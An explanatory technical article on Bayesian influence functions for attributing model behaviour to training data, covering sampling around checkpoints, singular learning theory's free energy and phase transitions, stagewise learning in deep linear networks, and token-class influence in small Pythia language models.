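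Bayesian influence of z on q = −Cov(ℓ(z; θ), ℓ(q; θ))

The covariance is positive when the two losses tend to be high and low at the same settings. Extra weight on z then lowers the query's average loss, so z is helpful. A negative covariance means z is harmful.

If every guess is equally probable beforehand, the posterior for the commuter's four journeys is a bell curve centred on 33.75 minutes with a variance of one quarter. The covariance between the loss on a 40-minute journey and the loss on the 29-minute query is −7.39, so the 40-minute journey is harmful. The classical formula, with the curvature of the total loss (4) as its Hessian, gives −7.42. The two values differ by 0.03 because the classical formula treats the losses as straight lines, while they are actually curves. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the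 classical formula is the leading term of the Bayesian one whenever the model has a single, well-curved minimum, and that the other terms matter less as the dataset grows.

### Sampling around a checkpoint

The full posterior of a large network is infeasible to compute and does not depend on the checkpoint. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a bell curve centred on the checkpoint θ_c. This multiplies the probability of each setting by exp(−(γ/2) × squared distance from θ_c). The localization strength γ determines how quickly this factor falls with distance.

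The estimator draws samples from this localized posterior in five steps:

1. Load the checkpoint's parameters.
2. Compute and record the loss of every training example and query of interest.
3. Compute the gradient on a small batch of training data and take a step against it. In the same step, pull the parameters back towards the checkpoint and add random noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several hundred times, then start again from the checkpoint with different noise. Each such sequence is a chain.
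5. Put the recorded losses from all chains together and compute the covariance for each pair of examples.

The update in step 3 is

θ_new = θ − (s/2) × [nβ × (average gradient on the batch) + γ(θ − θ_c)] + noise of variance s

where s is the step size, n is the number of training examples and β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly the data shape the distribution. In practice, researchers tune nβ as a single number. Without the noise, this would be gradient descent with a spring attached to the checkpoint. The noise spreads the samples out, and with small enough steps and enough of them, their distribution approaches the localized posterior. The procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Lee and colleagues use a version that adapts the step size for each parameter, as Adam does, because it is less sensitive to the choice of s.

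Kreer and colleagues ran five chains of 1,000 samples each on a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The influence scores linked words with their translations, such as "She" and "elle", and numerals with their spellings. Because a language model computes a separate loss for each token, a single set of samples gives the influence of every token on every other token.

The batches in step 3 and the examples in step 2 can come from different sources, so a researcher can score a text that training has not reached, or one that was never in the training data, without the text affecting the sampling. The score of an unseen text describes the effect of adding it, while the score of a text already used in training describes the effect of changing its existing weight. Neither score measures how the text affected the model in the past.

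### How far the samples spread

The localization strength γ affects more than the precision of the estimate. Suppose the commuter's guess is 20 minutes, as it is on Monday morning, and the posterior uses all four journeys, as it would for a researcher with the whole dataset. The distribution is a bell curve at every value of γ, so the covariance between the 40-minute journey and the query can be calculated exactly.

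| Localization strength γ | Centre of the samples (minutes) | Covariance | The 40-minute journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 20.6 | 1.64 | Helpful |
| 4 | 26.9 | 3.49 | Helpful |
| 1 | 31.0 | −3.58 | Harmful |
| 0 | 33.75 | −7.39 | Harmful |

With a strong pull, the samples stay near 20 minutes, where a higher guess would reduce the error on both the 40-minute journey and the query. With a weak pull, the four journeys move the samples past 29 minutes, and a higher guess then helps only with the 40-minute journey. Both results are correct for the distributions they were measured on, but only the one with the strong pull describes the checkpoint.

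Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of the localized score is the damped classical formula, with γ as the damping constant. Their derivation assumes that the checkpoint is a minimum, but an intermediate checkpoint is not one. The covariance exists at any checkpoint, even where the loss curves downwards, but the samples can drift away from an unconverged model if γ is too small, as the commuter's table shows.

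A similar disagreement over direction appeared in an image classifier. For a query image of a lemon, images of oranges were helpful according to the Bayesian score but harmful according to EK-FAC, a common approximation of the classical formula. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different resolutions. Images of oranges could help the model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell lemons from oranges. They have not tested this explanation. They also write that there is not yet a rigorous understanding of how to choose β and γ.

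### Comparing scores across examples and checkpoints

An example whose loss varies a lot between samples can have a large covariance with almost any other loss. A common remedy is to divide the covariance by the standard deviations of both losses, which gives their correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Lee and colleagues use the correlation for language models and found it more stable than the raw covariance.

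Normalization keeps the sign but changes what a trend over training means. Suppose the covariance is 0.02 and both standard deviations are 0.2 at one checkpoint, and the covariance is 0.002 and both standard deviations are 0.05 at a later one. The correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although the effect of a small change in weight falls to a tenth of its earlier size. Normalized influence can therefore rise because the losses have become less variable, even if the example doesn't matter more.

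*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses this correlation to compare original and rewritten training responses. It compares the two versions within a checkpoint, using the same samples for both, and does not treat absolute values from different checkpoints as directly comparable because the localized posterior changes with the checkpoint. Comparing influence over training requires more caution, particularly when the claim depends on the height of a peak. A change of sign is easier to interpret, provided it persists across reasonable values of β and γ.

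### Cost and accuracy compared with EK-FAC

EK-FAC approximates the Hessian one layer at a time, using two much smaller matrices to represent each layer's curvature. Fitting these matrices takes time that grows with the cube of the layer's width, and scoring then requires a gradient calculation for each pair of training example and query. The Bayesian method has no fitting stage, but it must compute the loss on every example of interest for each sample it draws.

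Whether EK-FAC or the Bayesian method is faster depends on the size of the model and the number of scores. On an image network of about two million parameters, EK-FAC was roughly five times faster. Kreer and colleagues then scored 400 text sequences against 18 queries on Pythia models of increasing size. With 2,000 samples, the Bayesian method needs 836,000 loss evaluations for this, in addition to the sampler's own gradient steps. It was still about a hundred times faster for the largest models, mainly because EK-FAC's fitting stage used a million texts. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, EK-FAC's fitted matrices also took up 41 gigabytes of disk space.

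Fitting a curvature approximation is even less attractive for studying influence over training, because the curvature changes and each checkpoint needs its own fit. Lee and colleagues chose the Bayesian method partly for this reason, as they wanted to study many checkpoints using only a small part of the data. EK-FAC is the better choice for running many queries over a large dataset on one finished model.

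The evidence that the Bayesian method is accurate is weaker for language models than for image models. Kreer and colleagues trained image networks on 100 random subsets of a dataset and correlated the measured query losses with those each method predicted. The Bayesian method roughly matched EK-FAC, slightly better on small sets of examples and slightly worse on large ones. In a similar test that fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text, the average correlation was 0.11 for the Bayesian method, 0.22 for EK-FAC and 0.20 for a plain product of gradients, with standard deviations between 0.11 and 0.13. The Bayesian result was the best from a wide search over settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it. Until they do, a Bayesian influence score for a language model is poor evidence of what retraining would do.

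### Free energy and competing solutions

The argument that influence should change in stages comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings produce the same outputs. In a regular model, which has one best setting and positive curvature in every direction, the posterior narrows steadily around that setting as data accumulate. In a singular model, such as a neural network, the posterior can instead move between regions of parameter space, which Lee and colleagues call phases.

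The theory measures the complexity of a solution by its local learning coefficient, λ (not the damping constant λ in SOURCE). This coefficient describes how fast the volume of nearby acceptable settings shrinks as the allowed extra loss decreases. If the loss is θ², cutting the allowed extra loss to a hundredth shrinks the range of acceptable values to a tenth, because 0.01 to the power of 1/2 is 0.1. The exponent, 1/2, is λ. If the loss is θ⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, the same cut shrinks the range only to about a third, and λ is 1/4.

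In a regular model, the learning coefficient λ is half the number of parameters. The network whose best settings lie on the curve ab = 6 has two parameters but a λ of 1/2 instead of 1, because moving along the curve doesn't change the loss. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, a model is simple in this theory if its λ is small, even if it has many parameters. Researchers estimate λ with the same kind of sampling as Bayesian influence. The less the loss rises as the samples spread out from the checkpoint, the smaller the estimate.

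The posterior probability of a whole phase depends on both its loss and its volume. With n data points and a lowest average loss of L, the best settings contribute a factor of exp(−nL). Settings whose extra loss is below about 1/n fit nearly as well, and their volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ. Multiplying the two factors and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The phase with the lowest free energy has the highest posterior probability. The first term penalizes a poor fit to the data and grows in proportion to n, while the second penalizes complexity and grows only with the logarithm of n. A simple solution can therefore be more probable when data are scarce but become less probable than a more accurate one as n grows.

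Suppose the simple solution's average loss is higher by 0.01, and the complex solution's learning coefficient is higher by 5. Their free energies are equal when 0.01n = 5 log n, near n = 4,170.

| Data points n | Cost of the simple solution's worse fit (0.01n) | Cost of the complex solution's complexity (5 log n) | Posterior share of the simple solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 34.5 | Almost 100% |
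| 3,920 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 90% |
| 4,170 | 41.7 | 41.7 | About 50% |
| 4,420 | 44.2 | 42.0 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 46.1 | Almost 0% |

Most of the switch happens within about 500 data points, although neither solution changes. The position shown in the table is approximate, because the formula leaves out smaller terms. If those terms differed by 2 between the solutions, the switch would move by about 230 data points.

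Lee and colleagues also describe transitions between solutions with the same lowest loss. In these transitions, the terms that grow with n cancel, so the smaller terms determine which solution is favored, and the learning coefficient can fall instead of rising.

### How a change of phase alters influence

During the switch, the posterior covers both phases, which adds a new source of covariance between the losses on an example z and the query q. Let π be the posterior share of the first phase, and let C₁ and C₂ be the covariances of the two losses within the first and second phases. Let d_z be the average loss on z in the first phase minus its average in the second, and let d_q be the same difference for q.

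The average loss of z in the first phase is (1 − π)d_z above its overall average, and in the second phase it is πd_z below. The same holds for the query with d_q. Multiplying the two deviations in each phase and weighting by the phase's share gives π(1 − π)²d_z d_q + (1 − π)π²d_z d_q, which simplifies to π(1 − π)d_z d_q. The total covariance is therefore

Cov = πC₁ + (1 − π)C₂ + π(1 − π)d_z d_q

The first two terms add up to the average influence within the phases. The last term comes from the difference between the phases. It is zero when the posterior lies entirely in one phase and largest when the posterior is split equally between the two.

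For example, suppose the covariance is 0.2 within each phase. Suppose also that the loss of z is 2 higher in the first phase than in the second, and the query's loss is 1 lower, so d_z is 2 and d_q is −1.

| Share of the first phase | Within phases | Between phases | Total covariance | Example z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Helpful |
| 90% | 0.2 | −0.18 | 0.02 | Barely helpful |
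| 75% | 0.2 | −0.375 | −0.175 | Harmful |
| 50% | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful |
| 25% | 0.2 | −0.375 | −0.175 | Harmful |
| 10% | 0.2 | −0.18 | 0.02 | Barely helpful |
| 0% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Helpful |

The example z is helpful, then harmful, then helpful again, although its influence within each phase never changes. In the middle of the transition, extra weight on z moves probability towards the second phase, where z has a lower loss and the query has a higher one. Away from the transition, extra weight moves almost no probability. If the posterior shares follow the free-energy example, z is harmful from about n = 3,930 to n = 4,400. This assumes that the covariance within the phases stays at 0.2, but in practice it usually shrinks as data accumulate.

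A reversal is not inevitable. If the covariance within the phases were 0.6, the total would fall to 0.1 at the midpoint and z would stay helpful. If the query's loss were also lower in the second phase, with d_q equal to 1, the total would rise from 0.2 to a peak of 0.7. If the query's loss were the same in both phases, the last term would be zero however much z's loss changed. A lasting reversal requires different covariances within the two phases, such as 0.2 in the first and −0.1 in the second.

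Lee and colleagues predict from this that influence can change sign during a transition and can peak when the phases have equal shares. They add that the largest peaks should occur for the examples on which the phases differ most, so influence could be used to find out what a transition is about. They report matching patterns in a small network that learns a hierarchy of categories and in Pythia models.

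Normalized scores would show the same reversal but with a smaller peak, because the transition also makes each loss more variable. If both losses have a variance of 1 within each phase, the correlation in the worked example falls from 0.2 to −0.19 at the midpoint, while the covariance falls to −0.3.

### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

The theory describes how a posterior changes as the number of data points, n, grows, whereas an optimizer takes steps. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) explicitly defines "learning process" as the way the posterior evolves as n increases. In ordinary training, n may not increase at all. Lee and colleagues study a small network that trains on the same eight examples at every step, so n stays at 8, yet the network learns in stages. The estimator does not reproduce a growing n either. For that network,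 Lee and colleagues report the scores for a whole run at one value each of β and γ, so only the checkpoint changes.

Lee and colleagues call this gap the main theoretical limitation of their work. They use Bayesian learning as an idealized model of training, derive predictions from it and test them on networks trained with ordinary optimizers. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the same approach as treating the neighbourhoods along the training path as the phases of a Bayesian model. Conclusions about real training drawn from the free-energy argument are therefore hypotheses that need experimental evidence.

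There is some reason to take the analogy seriously. *Math for AI safety* cites work that derives stochastic gradient descent, along with many other optimizers, as an approximation to a single Bayesian update rule. It also reports that a network's estimated local learning coefficient jumps at particular moments in training as new internal structure forms. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds little reason in advance to expect gradient descent to favor the same solutions as a posterior, but cites growing experimental evidence that it does. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cautions that most of the evidence on learning coefficients comes from matching the jumps to known events after training had finished. Nobody has yet used the jumps to predict a transition.

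The order of limits can also make the two processes differ. A sampler with a little noise eventually crosses any barrier between two solutions, so its long-run distribution does not depend on its starting point, whereas gradient descent without noise stays on the side where it started. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) notes that letting the noise go to zero after an infinitely long run can therefore give a different result from removing the noise first. A training run is finite, and its noise depends on the batches, so neither limit describes it exactly.

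A more direct problem is that the estimator needs samples from both phases to measure the between-phase term, but localization keeps the samples near one checkpoint, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) explains. With γ at 1,000, localization multiplies the probability of a setting at a distance of 1 from the checkpoint by exp(−500). At a distance of 0.1, the factor is exp(−5), or about 0.7%. Kreer and colleagues used values of γ from 300 to 50,000. The sampler therefore probably often never reaches the other phase, which would leave the between-phase term out of the measured scores. This is an inference from the method's definition, not an experimental finding.

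If the inference is right, a measured peak or reversal would usually come from influence changing within the current neighbourhood as the checkpoint moves, rather than from the mixture of two phases in the derivation. The exception would be a checkpoint close to the boundary between phases, where samples might fall on both sides. Researchers could check for this by seeing whether the recorded losses form two separate clusters.

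### Other explanations for stages

Influence can change sign without a phase change. The commuter's model is regular, with one best guess and constant curvature, yet the 40-minute journey changes from helpful to harmful once her guess passes 29 minutes. For regular models, the theory predicts steady learning when the posterior is already centred on the best setting, but an optimizer still moving towards that setting can pass the point that is best for a particular query. A sign change at an intermediate checkpoint is therefore compatible with the phase account, but by itself is weak evidence for it.

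Optimization theory offers another explanation for stages that doesn't involve a posterior. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero and the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. In the network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, the point where both are zero is a saddle. Each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, so if both start near zero, they change slowly at first. Once they have grown a little, each speeds up the other's growth and the loss drops quickly.

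Larger networks can pass close to several saddles in turn. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes this for linear networks, which only multiply matrices. Starting from small parameters, they learn the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. The loss alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops, and the network becomes more complex at each drop. This looks like a series of phase transitions, but the timing depends on the starting point and the optimizer rather than on the number of data points. Proofs exist for linear networks and some networks with two layers. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), showing the same behaviour throughout training in deeper networks remains an open problem.

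The choice of optimizer can determine whether stages appear. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, studied Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of its updates across directions. Muon learned features in parallel when each step used the full dataset, but the noise from small batches made it learn them one at a time. The free energy depends on the data, the model and the prior but not the optimizer, so it cannot explain this difference. The free-energy and saddle-based accounts may be compatible in some cases, but a result that depends on the optimizer favours the saddle-based one.

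Even a real and sudden change in behaviour may have gradual causes. Suppose a test counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 95%, the chance of a fully correct answer jumps from 11% to 60%. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reviews the argument that such scoring rules produce some apparent jumps in ability. It concludes that the argument does not cover every case, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures such as the loss on individual examples. Influence scores avoid this particular problem because they use continuous losses.

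The combined contributions of many parts can have a similar effect. The survey describes controlled experiments in which many attention heads (the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) gradually learned to continue repeated sequences. Their contributions were largely additive, and together they produced a sharp improvement in the model as a whole. The influence between two groups of tokens could likewise rise suddenly without an abrupt change in any one head.

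## A small network in which the changes can be calculated

Lee and colleagues first tested their predictions on a network small enough for its learning to follow a known formula. The network learns to predict the features of a living thing from its identity, for example that a canary can fly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) had used the same kind of network in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to study how children acquire concepts. Children usually learn broad distinctions, such as between animals and plants, before narrow ones.

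Lee and colleagues trained a network to predict 15 features of eight living things, among them a dog, a cat, a sparrow, a penguin and a pine. A complete family tree of eight items would give 15 features, with one shared by all eight, one for each half of the tree, one for each pair and one for each item. The input is a list of eight numbers, with a 1 in the item's own position and 0 everywhere else, so a dog's input is no more like a cat's than like a pine's. A linear layer maps this list to 50 hidden units, and a second linear layer maps those units to the 15 predicted features. They initialized the network with very small random parameters and trained it for 10,000 epochs.

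### Distinctions as modes

A table of which items have which features breaks down into a sum of simpler tables, called singular modes. Each mode has a pattern over items, a pattern over features and a strength. In the mode that separates animals from plants, the item pattern is positive for every animal and negative for every plant, and the feature pattern is positive for animal features and negative for plant features. The strength measures how much of the table the mode explains. Broad distinctions involve more items and features than narrow ones, so their modes are usually stronger.

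The network learns each mode almost independently of the others. A mode passes through one effective parameter in the first layer, a, and one in the second, b, much like the network that multiplies its input by a and then by b. Its current strength in the network is g = ab. As in that network, each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, and it is also proportional to the strength still missing, s − g. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and g grows at the rate

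τ dg/dt = 2g(s − g)

Here s is the mode's strength in the data and τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth starts slowly, as it does near any saddle, and slows again once little is missing. With a starting strength of g₀, the solution is

g(t) = s exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀)

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had already derived this curve in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013). It reaches half its final height at time (τ/2s) log(s/g₀ − 1), so strong modes rise first.

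The table shows the formula's results for the tree of eight items, assuming each feature is 0 or 1. The time constant is 1 and every mode starts at 0.001.

| What the network learns | Number of modes | Strength | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all eight items have in common | 1 | 3.87 | 1.07 |
| Animals versus plants | 1 | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Groups within each, such as mammals versus birds | 2 | 1.73 | 2.15 |
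| Items within a group, such as dog versus cat | 4 | 1.00 | 3.45 |

The stages come from having two layers. A single-layer network can represent the same predictions, but its modes grow from zero as s(1 − exp(−t/τ)), and all of them reach half strength at t = 0.69τ. In that network, training on a dog could never change the predictions for a sparrow, because each item has its own column of parameters and updating one column doesn't change the others. With two layers, the items still have separate parameters in the first layer but share those in the second, and all influence between different items comes from these shared parameters.

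Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. Saxe and colleagues trained a network on a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with one feature common to all four, one for animals, one for plants and one for each item. Only the canary can fly. Once the network has learned only what the four have in common, it predicts the average for each feature, so its prediction that the salmon can fly is a quarter. After the network has separated animals from plants, this prediction rises to half. It falls to zero only when the network tells birds from fish. The total error over all items and features falls throughout, but the error on the salmon's ability to fly first rises. During such a period, giving one animal more weight in training can make the predictions for another worse.

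### Why a dog first helps a sparrow and then harms it

We can work out the change of sign by hand with only two items, a dog and a sparrow. Suppose they share a mode of strength 3, and a mode of strength 1 distinguishes them. If both modes start at strength 0.001 and the time constant is 1, the shared mode reaches half strength at time 1.33 and the distinguishing mode at time 3.45. Between those times, the network predicts much the same features for both items.

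Comparing a run on both items with a run on the sparrow alone shows how the dog affects the sparrow's loss. When alone, the sparrow has no other item to share features with or differ from, so all its features belong to one mode, with a strength of √5, or about 2.24. The growth formula gives the sparrow's loss in both runs, where an item's loss is half its squared error.

| Time | Shared mode | Distinguishing mode | Sparrow's loss with the dog | Sparrow's loss without the dog | The dog |
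|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 2.32 | Helpful |
| 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.81 | Helpful |
| 2.00 | 2.95 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.13 | Harmful |
| 2.50 | 3.00 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.00 | Harmful |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.00 | Harmful |
| 4.00 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.00 | Slightly harmful |
| 6.00 | 3.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No effect |

These are whole-run removal effects. The dog speeds up learning of the features it shares with the sparrow, because their mode has a strength of 3 instead of 2.24. It slows down learning of the features that set the sparrow apart, whose mode has a strength of only 1. The first effect is larger until about time 1.9, when the shared features are nearly complete, and the second is larger after that. The harm is greatest at about 2.3, while the distinguishing mode is still below a tenth of its final strength.

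By the end of training, the network predicts the sparrow's features correctly with or without the dog, so removing the dog has no effect. The classical formula also gives a score of zero then, because the sparrow's loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Attribution based on the finished network would therefore show no influence of the dog on the sparrow, though the dog had lowered the sparrow's loss by 1.00 at one point in training and raised it by 0.19 at another.

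### The effect of a small extra weight

Lee and colleagues derived a formula for the effect of giving an item a small extra weight ε instead of removing it. They calculated how the extra weight changes the modes of the data, then put the changed modes into the growth formula. The following calculation applies their formula to the dog and the sparrow when the network has fully learned the shared mode but none of the distinguishing one.

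1. Describe each item by two numbers, its amount of the shared feature pattern and its amount of the distinguishing one. Each item takes a fraction 1/√2 of each mode, so the dog is (2.12, 0.71) and the sparrow is (2.12, −0.71).
2. Before the change, the network's prediction for the sparrow is (2.12, 0). The first number is right and the second is too high by 0.71, which gives a loss of 0.25.
3. Extra weight on the dog tilts the feature pattern of the shared mode towards the dog's features. The size of the tilt is (1 × 1.5 + 3 × 0.5)ε / (3² − 1²) = 0.375ε. The 1 and 3 are the strengths of the modes, and the 1.5 and 0.5 are the parts of the dog's extra weight that link one mode's features to the other mode's items.
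4. The sparrow uses the shared mode too, so the second number in its prediction rises from 0 to 2.12 × 0.375ε, or 0.80ε.
5. The correct value is −0.71, so the prediction has moved further away. The sparrow's loss rises by about 0.71 × 0.80ε = 0.56ε.

The dog therefore harms the sparrow's prediction at this stage. The tilt would do little damage if the network had already learned the distinguishing mode, which could correct the prediction. The damage also depends on the gap between the two modes' strengths. If the distinguishing mode had a strength of 2.9, its features would be almost as prominent in the data as the shared ones, and the same extra weight would tilt the shared mode much further.

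At an earlier time of 1.33, the same formula gives a fall in the sparrow's loss of about 1.6ε. The extra weight raises the strength of the shared mode from 3 to 3 + 1.5ε, which makes it grow sooner, and at that time most of the sparrow's loss comes from shared features the network has yet to learn. (One of the solutions in the derivation has the opposite sign to the equation it is meant to solve. The figure of 1.6ε uses the sign that satisfies the equation, and 0.56ε is the same with either sign.)

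The derivation also simplifies what extra weight means. It changes the correlation between items and features but not the correlations among the inputs, which is equivalent to training on a dog whose features are all larger by a factor of 1 + ε. Actually increasing the weight on the dog's loss would change both. Including both changes in the calculation halves the tilt, but the sparrow's loss still rises, by 0.28ε, so the simplification affects the size of the effect but not its direction.

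### Three measures on the eight-item network

Lee and colleagues compared three measures of influence in the full network throughout training. The first was Bayesian influence, sampled around each checkpoint. The second was their analytical formula with ε set to −0.1, which removes a tenth of an item's weight. The third was whole-run removal, in which they replaced an item's input and features with zeros.

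All three showed similar patterns. While the network was learning to separate animals from plants, the dog was helpful to the sparrow and harmful to the pine. The dog later became harmful to the sparrow as the network began to separate mammals from birds. Its effects on the cat and the penguin looked alike early in training and diverged later. Lee and colleagues also plotted how similar the hidden units' activity was for the different items. The dog was most harmful to each item at about the time that item's path separated from the dog's.

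The second and third measures agree, as expected, because the analytical formula applies its change of weight from the first epoch and so describes a small version of whole-run removal. The derivation assumes that the network's modes stay aligned with those of the data, and the agreement mostly confirms that its approximations are good enough for this network.

Bayesian influence provides a more demanding comparison, because it uses only checkpoints from the original run, not the run without the dog. But Lee and colleagues varied the inverse temperature, localization strength and step size, and plotted the combination whose curves correlated best with the removal results, so the close match in the plot is partly a result of this selection.

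Selecting the best settings does not entirely explain the match. The correlation changed smoothly as the settings changed, so the best combination was not an isolated lucky one. Lee and colleagues had also narrowed the range of settings beforehand with a separate test of whether the sampler recovered the local learning coefficient, whose true value is known for deep linear networks. The damped classical formula, computed at the same checkpoints, showed a consistent trend. The experiment shows that some reasonable settings reproduce the removal pattern. It is less helpful for choosing settings for a large model, where the removal runs needed to identify them would take too much compute.

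High localization strengths and small steps generally gave the best match. These settings keep the samples close to the checkpoint, so the peaks probably do not come from a mixture of two phases. The analytical derivation does not use a posterior, yet it produces the same reversals from gradient descent and the structure of the data. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that influence changes with the stages of learning, but it does not favour the free-energy explanation of those stages over the one based on saddles.

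### Leaving the dog out for 100 epochs

Leaving the dog out of the whole run cannot show when its presence mattered, because the difference between the two runs at epoch 6,000 includes the effects of leaving it out since the first epoch. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they left the dog out for only 100 epochs at a time, with a new starting point every 200 epochs. Each time, they added up the difference in another item's loss between the altered run and the original over those 100 epochs.

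For the cat, the result depended strongly on the starting point. Leaving out the dog raised the cat's loss most near epoch 3,000, when the dog was helpful, and lowered it most near epoch 6,000, when the dog was harmful. Both times matched the extremes of the Bayesian influence curve. The sparrow's critical period came earlier than the cat's, as the order of the modes suggests, because the network separates mammals from birds before it separates dogs from cats.

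This is good evidence for the checkpoint scores, and it comes from changing the training data. Briefly removing the dog comes close to testing checkpoint influence, although it takes away all of the dog's weight instead of changing it slightly.

The experiment does not measure any lasting effect. Lee and colleagues conclude that it identifies the critical window in which an item drives learning, but they report the loss *during* the window. The single-step and whole-run removal effects, by contrast, both let later training respond to the change. In this network, later training probably undoes most of the change. The dog returns after 100 epochs, and the network has enough hidden units to fit all eight items exactly, so with enough further training the cat's loss would approach zero whichever window had left the dog out. A window could be critical for how the cat's loss moves at the time and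 make no difference to the finished network.

A brief removal could still change how soon the network reaches a later stage, which would matter if training stopped before the network had learned everything. To measure that, the altered runs would have to be followed beyond the end of the window. Lee and colleagues followed altered runs for longer in a small language model, where they gave some tokens extra weight at different times.

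### How much depends on this kind of network

According to Saxe and colleagues, the growth formula applies when the learning rate is small, the starting parameters are small and about equal in size in the two layers, and the modes barely interact at the start. Smaller starting parameters make the stages more distinct. If the two modes in the dog and sparrow example start at 0.000001 instead of 0.001, they reach half strength at 2.49 and 6.91 units of time, and the gap between them more than doubles. The weaker mode still takes 2.2 units of time to rise from a tenth of full strength to nine tenths.

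Large starting parameters have the opposite effect, and a network that already has substantial knowledge can learn very differently. The formula is therefore of little use for understanding fine-tuning, in which training continues from an existing model. It also assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated, as they are for Lee and colleagues' eight items. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* extends the formula to a class of correlated inputs and finds that these correlations affect a mode's final strength but not how fast the network learns it.

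The stages persist despite the noise from small batches. Lee and colleagues used all eight items at every step, so their runs had no such noise, but simulations in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* compared training with and without it. The network learned the modes in the same order either way, but more slowly with noise.

It is less certain that the formula applies to nonlinear networks. In their 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks and networks with a nonlinear hidden layer on 32 items from a five-level tree, each with 1,000 features. The formula approximated the learning curves of both reasonably well, although they warn that the similarity probably depends on the problem. A language model has no fixed table of items and features from which to calculate its modes in advance, so Lee and colleagues had no analytical curve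 to compare with in their study of language models. They relied on Bayesian influence and outside evidence about when a model acquires particular abilities.

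## Influence between kinds of tokens and the formation of induction heads

Lee and colleagues looked for stages in a real language model by measuring how different kinds of tokens influence one another. At a series of public checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, they computed Bayesian influence, which is based on how two losses vary together over nearby parameter settings. They then studied one ability, continuing a repeated sequence, and tested whether giving extra weight to the relevant tokens has different effects at different times in training.

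### Six classes of token

Lee and colleagues measured influence between single tokens, which they sorted into six classes by their role in the text. The table applies the classes to two lines, "The wombat (a male) slept" and "The wombat woke", assuming that the tokenizer splits "wombat" into "wom" and "bat".

| Class | Which tokens belong to it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Word part | A piece of a word, but not its last piece | Both copies of "wom" |
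| Word end | The last piece of a word that takes several tokens | Both copies of "bat" |
| Formatting | Newlines and repeated characters used for layout | The line break |
| Left delimiter | A mark that opens a bracket or similar pair | "(" |
| Right delimiter | A mark that closes the pair | ")" |
| Induction pattern | A token that follows the same token as it did earlier in the text | The second "wom" and the second "bat" |

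The second "bat" belongs to two classes and "slept" to none.

The classes follow *Structural Inference* (2025), which examined how the attention heads of another small language model respond to changes in the data. The strongest pattern in the responses matched the division of text into words. Another separated word endings from induction patterns, and the heads that continue repeated sequences stood out in it. These results gave some reason to expect that the classes would matter inside a model.

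Lee and colleagues took 600 sequences of 55 tokens from the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. Around each checkpoint, they drew four chains of 200 parameter settings. This gave each of the 33,000 tokens a list of 800 losses, one per parameter setting, and the influence between two tokens is the correlation between their lists. Since there are more than 500 million pairs of tokens, they averaged the scores for each pair of token classes, over all pairs with one token from each class. They left out pairs of a token with itself, which would add perfect correlations wherever two classes overlap.

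The same average is the covariance of two lists of numbers, one for each class. Each list contains the class's average loss at every parameter setting, after each token's losses are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the covariance is positive, settings with a high average loss on one class tend to have a high average loss on the other, and extra weight on either class helps both. All pairs share the same 800 parameter settings, so averaging over millions of pairs removes less random error than the number of pairs suggests.

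Within a single class the two lists are identical, and the covariance of a list with itself is its variance, which is never negative. Excluding each token's pair with itself hardly changes this. For example, the average correlation among 101 tokens cannot be lower than −0.01. The tokens of a large class are therefore helpful to one another or neutral on average, whatever the model has learned, so only the strength of influence within a class can be informative, not its sign.

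To check whether individual scores also reflect the classes, Lee and colleagues predicted each token's class from the 30 tokens with the highest influence on it. They counted how many of the 30 belonged to each class, divided each count by the class's share of all tokens, and chose the class with the highest result. Suppose 12 of the 30 are word ends, which make up 30% of all tokens, and 3 are left delimiters, which make up 2%. The results are 40 and 150, so the prediction is a left delimiter. They report that the predictions generally improved during training and were better than chance for every class by the end.

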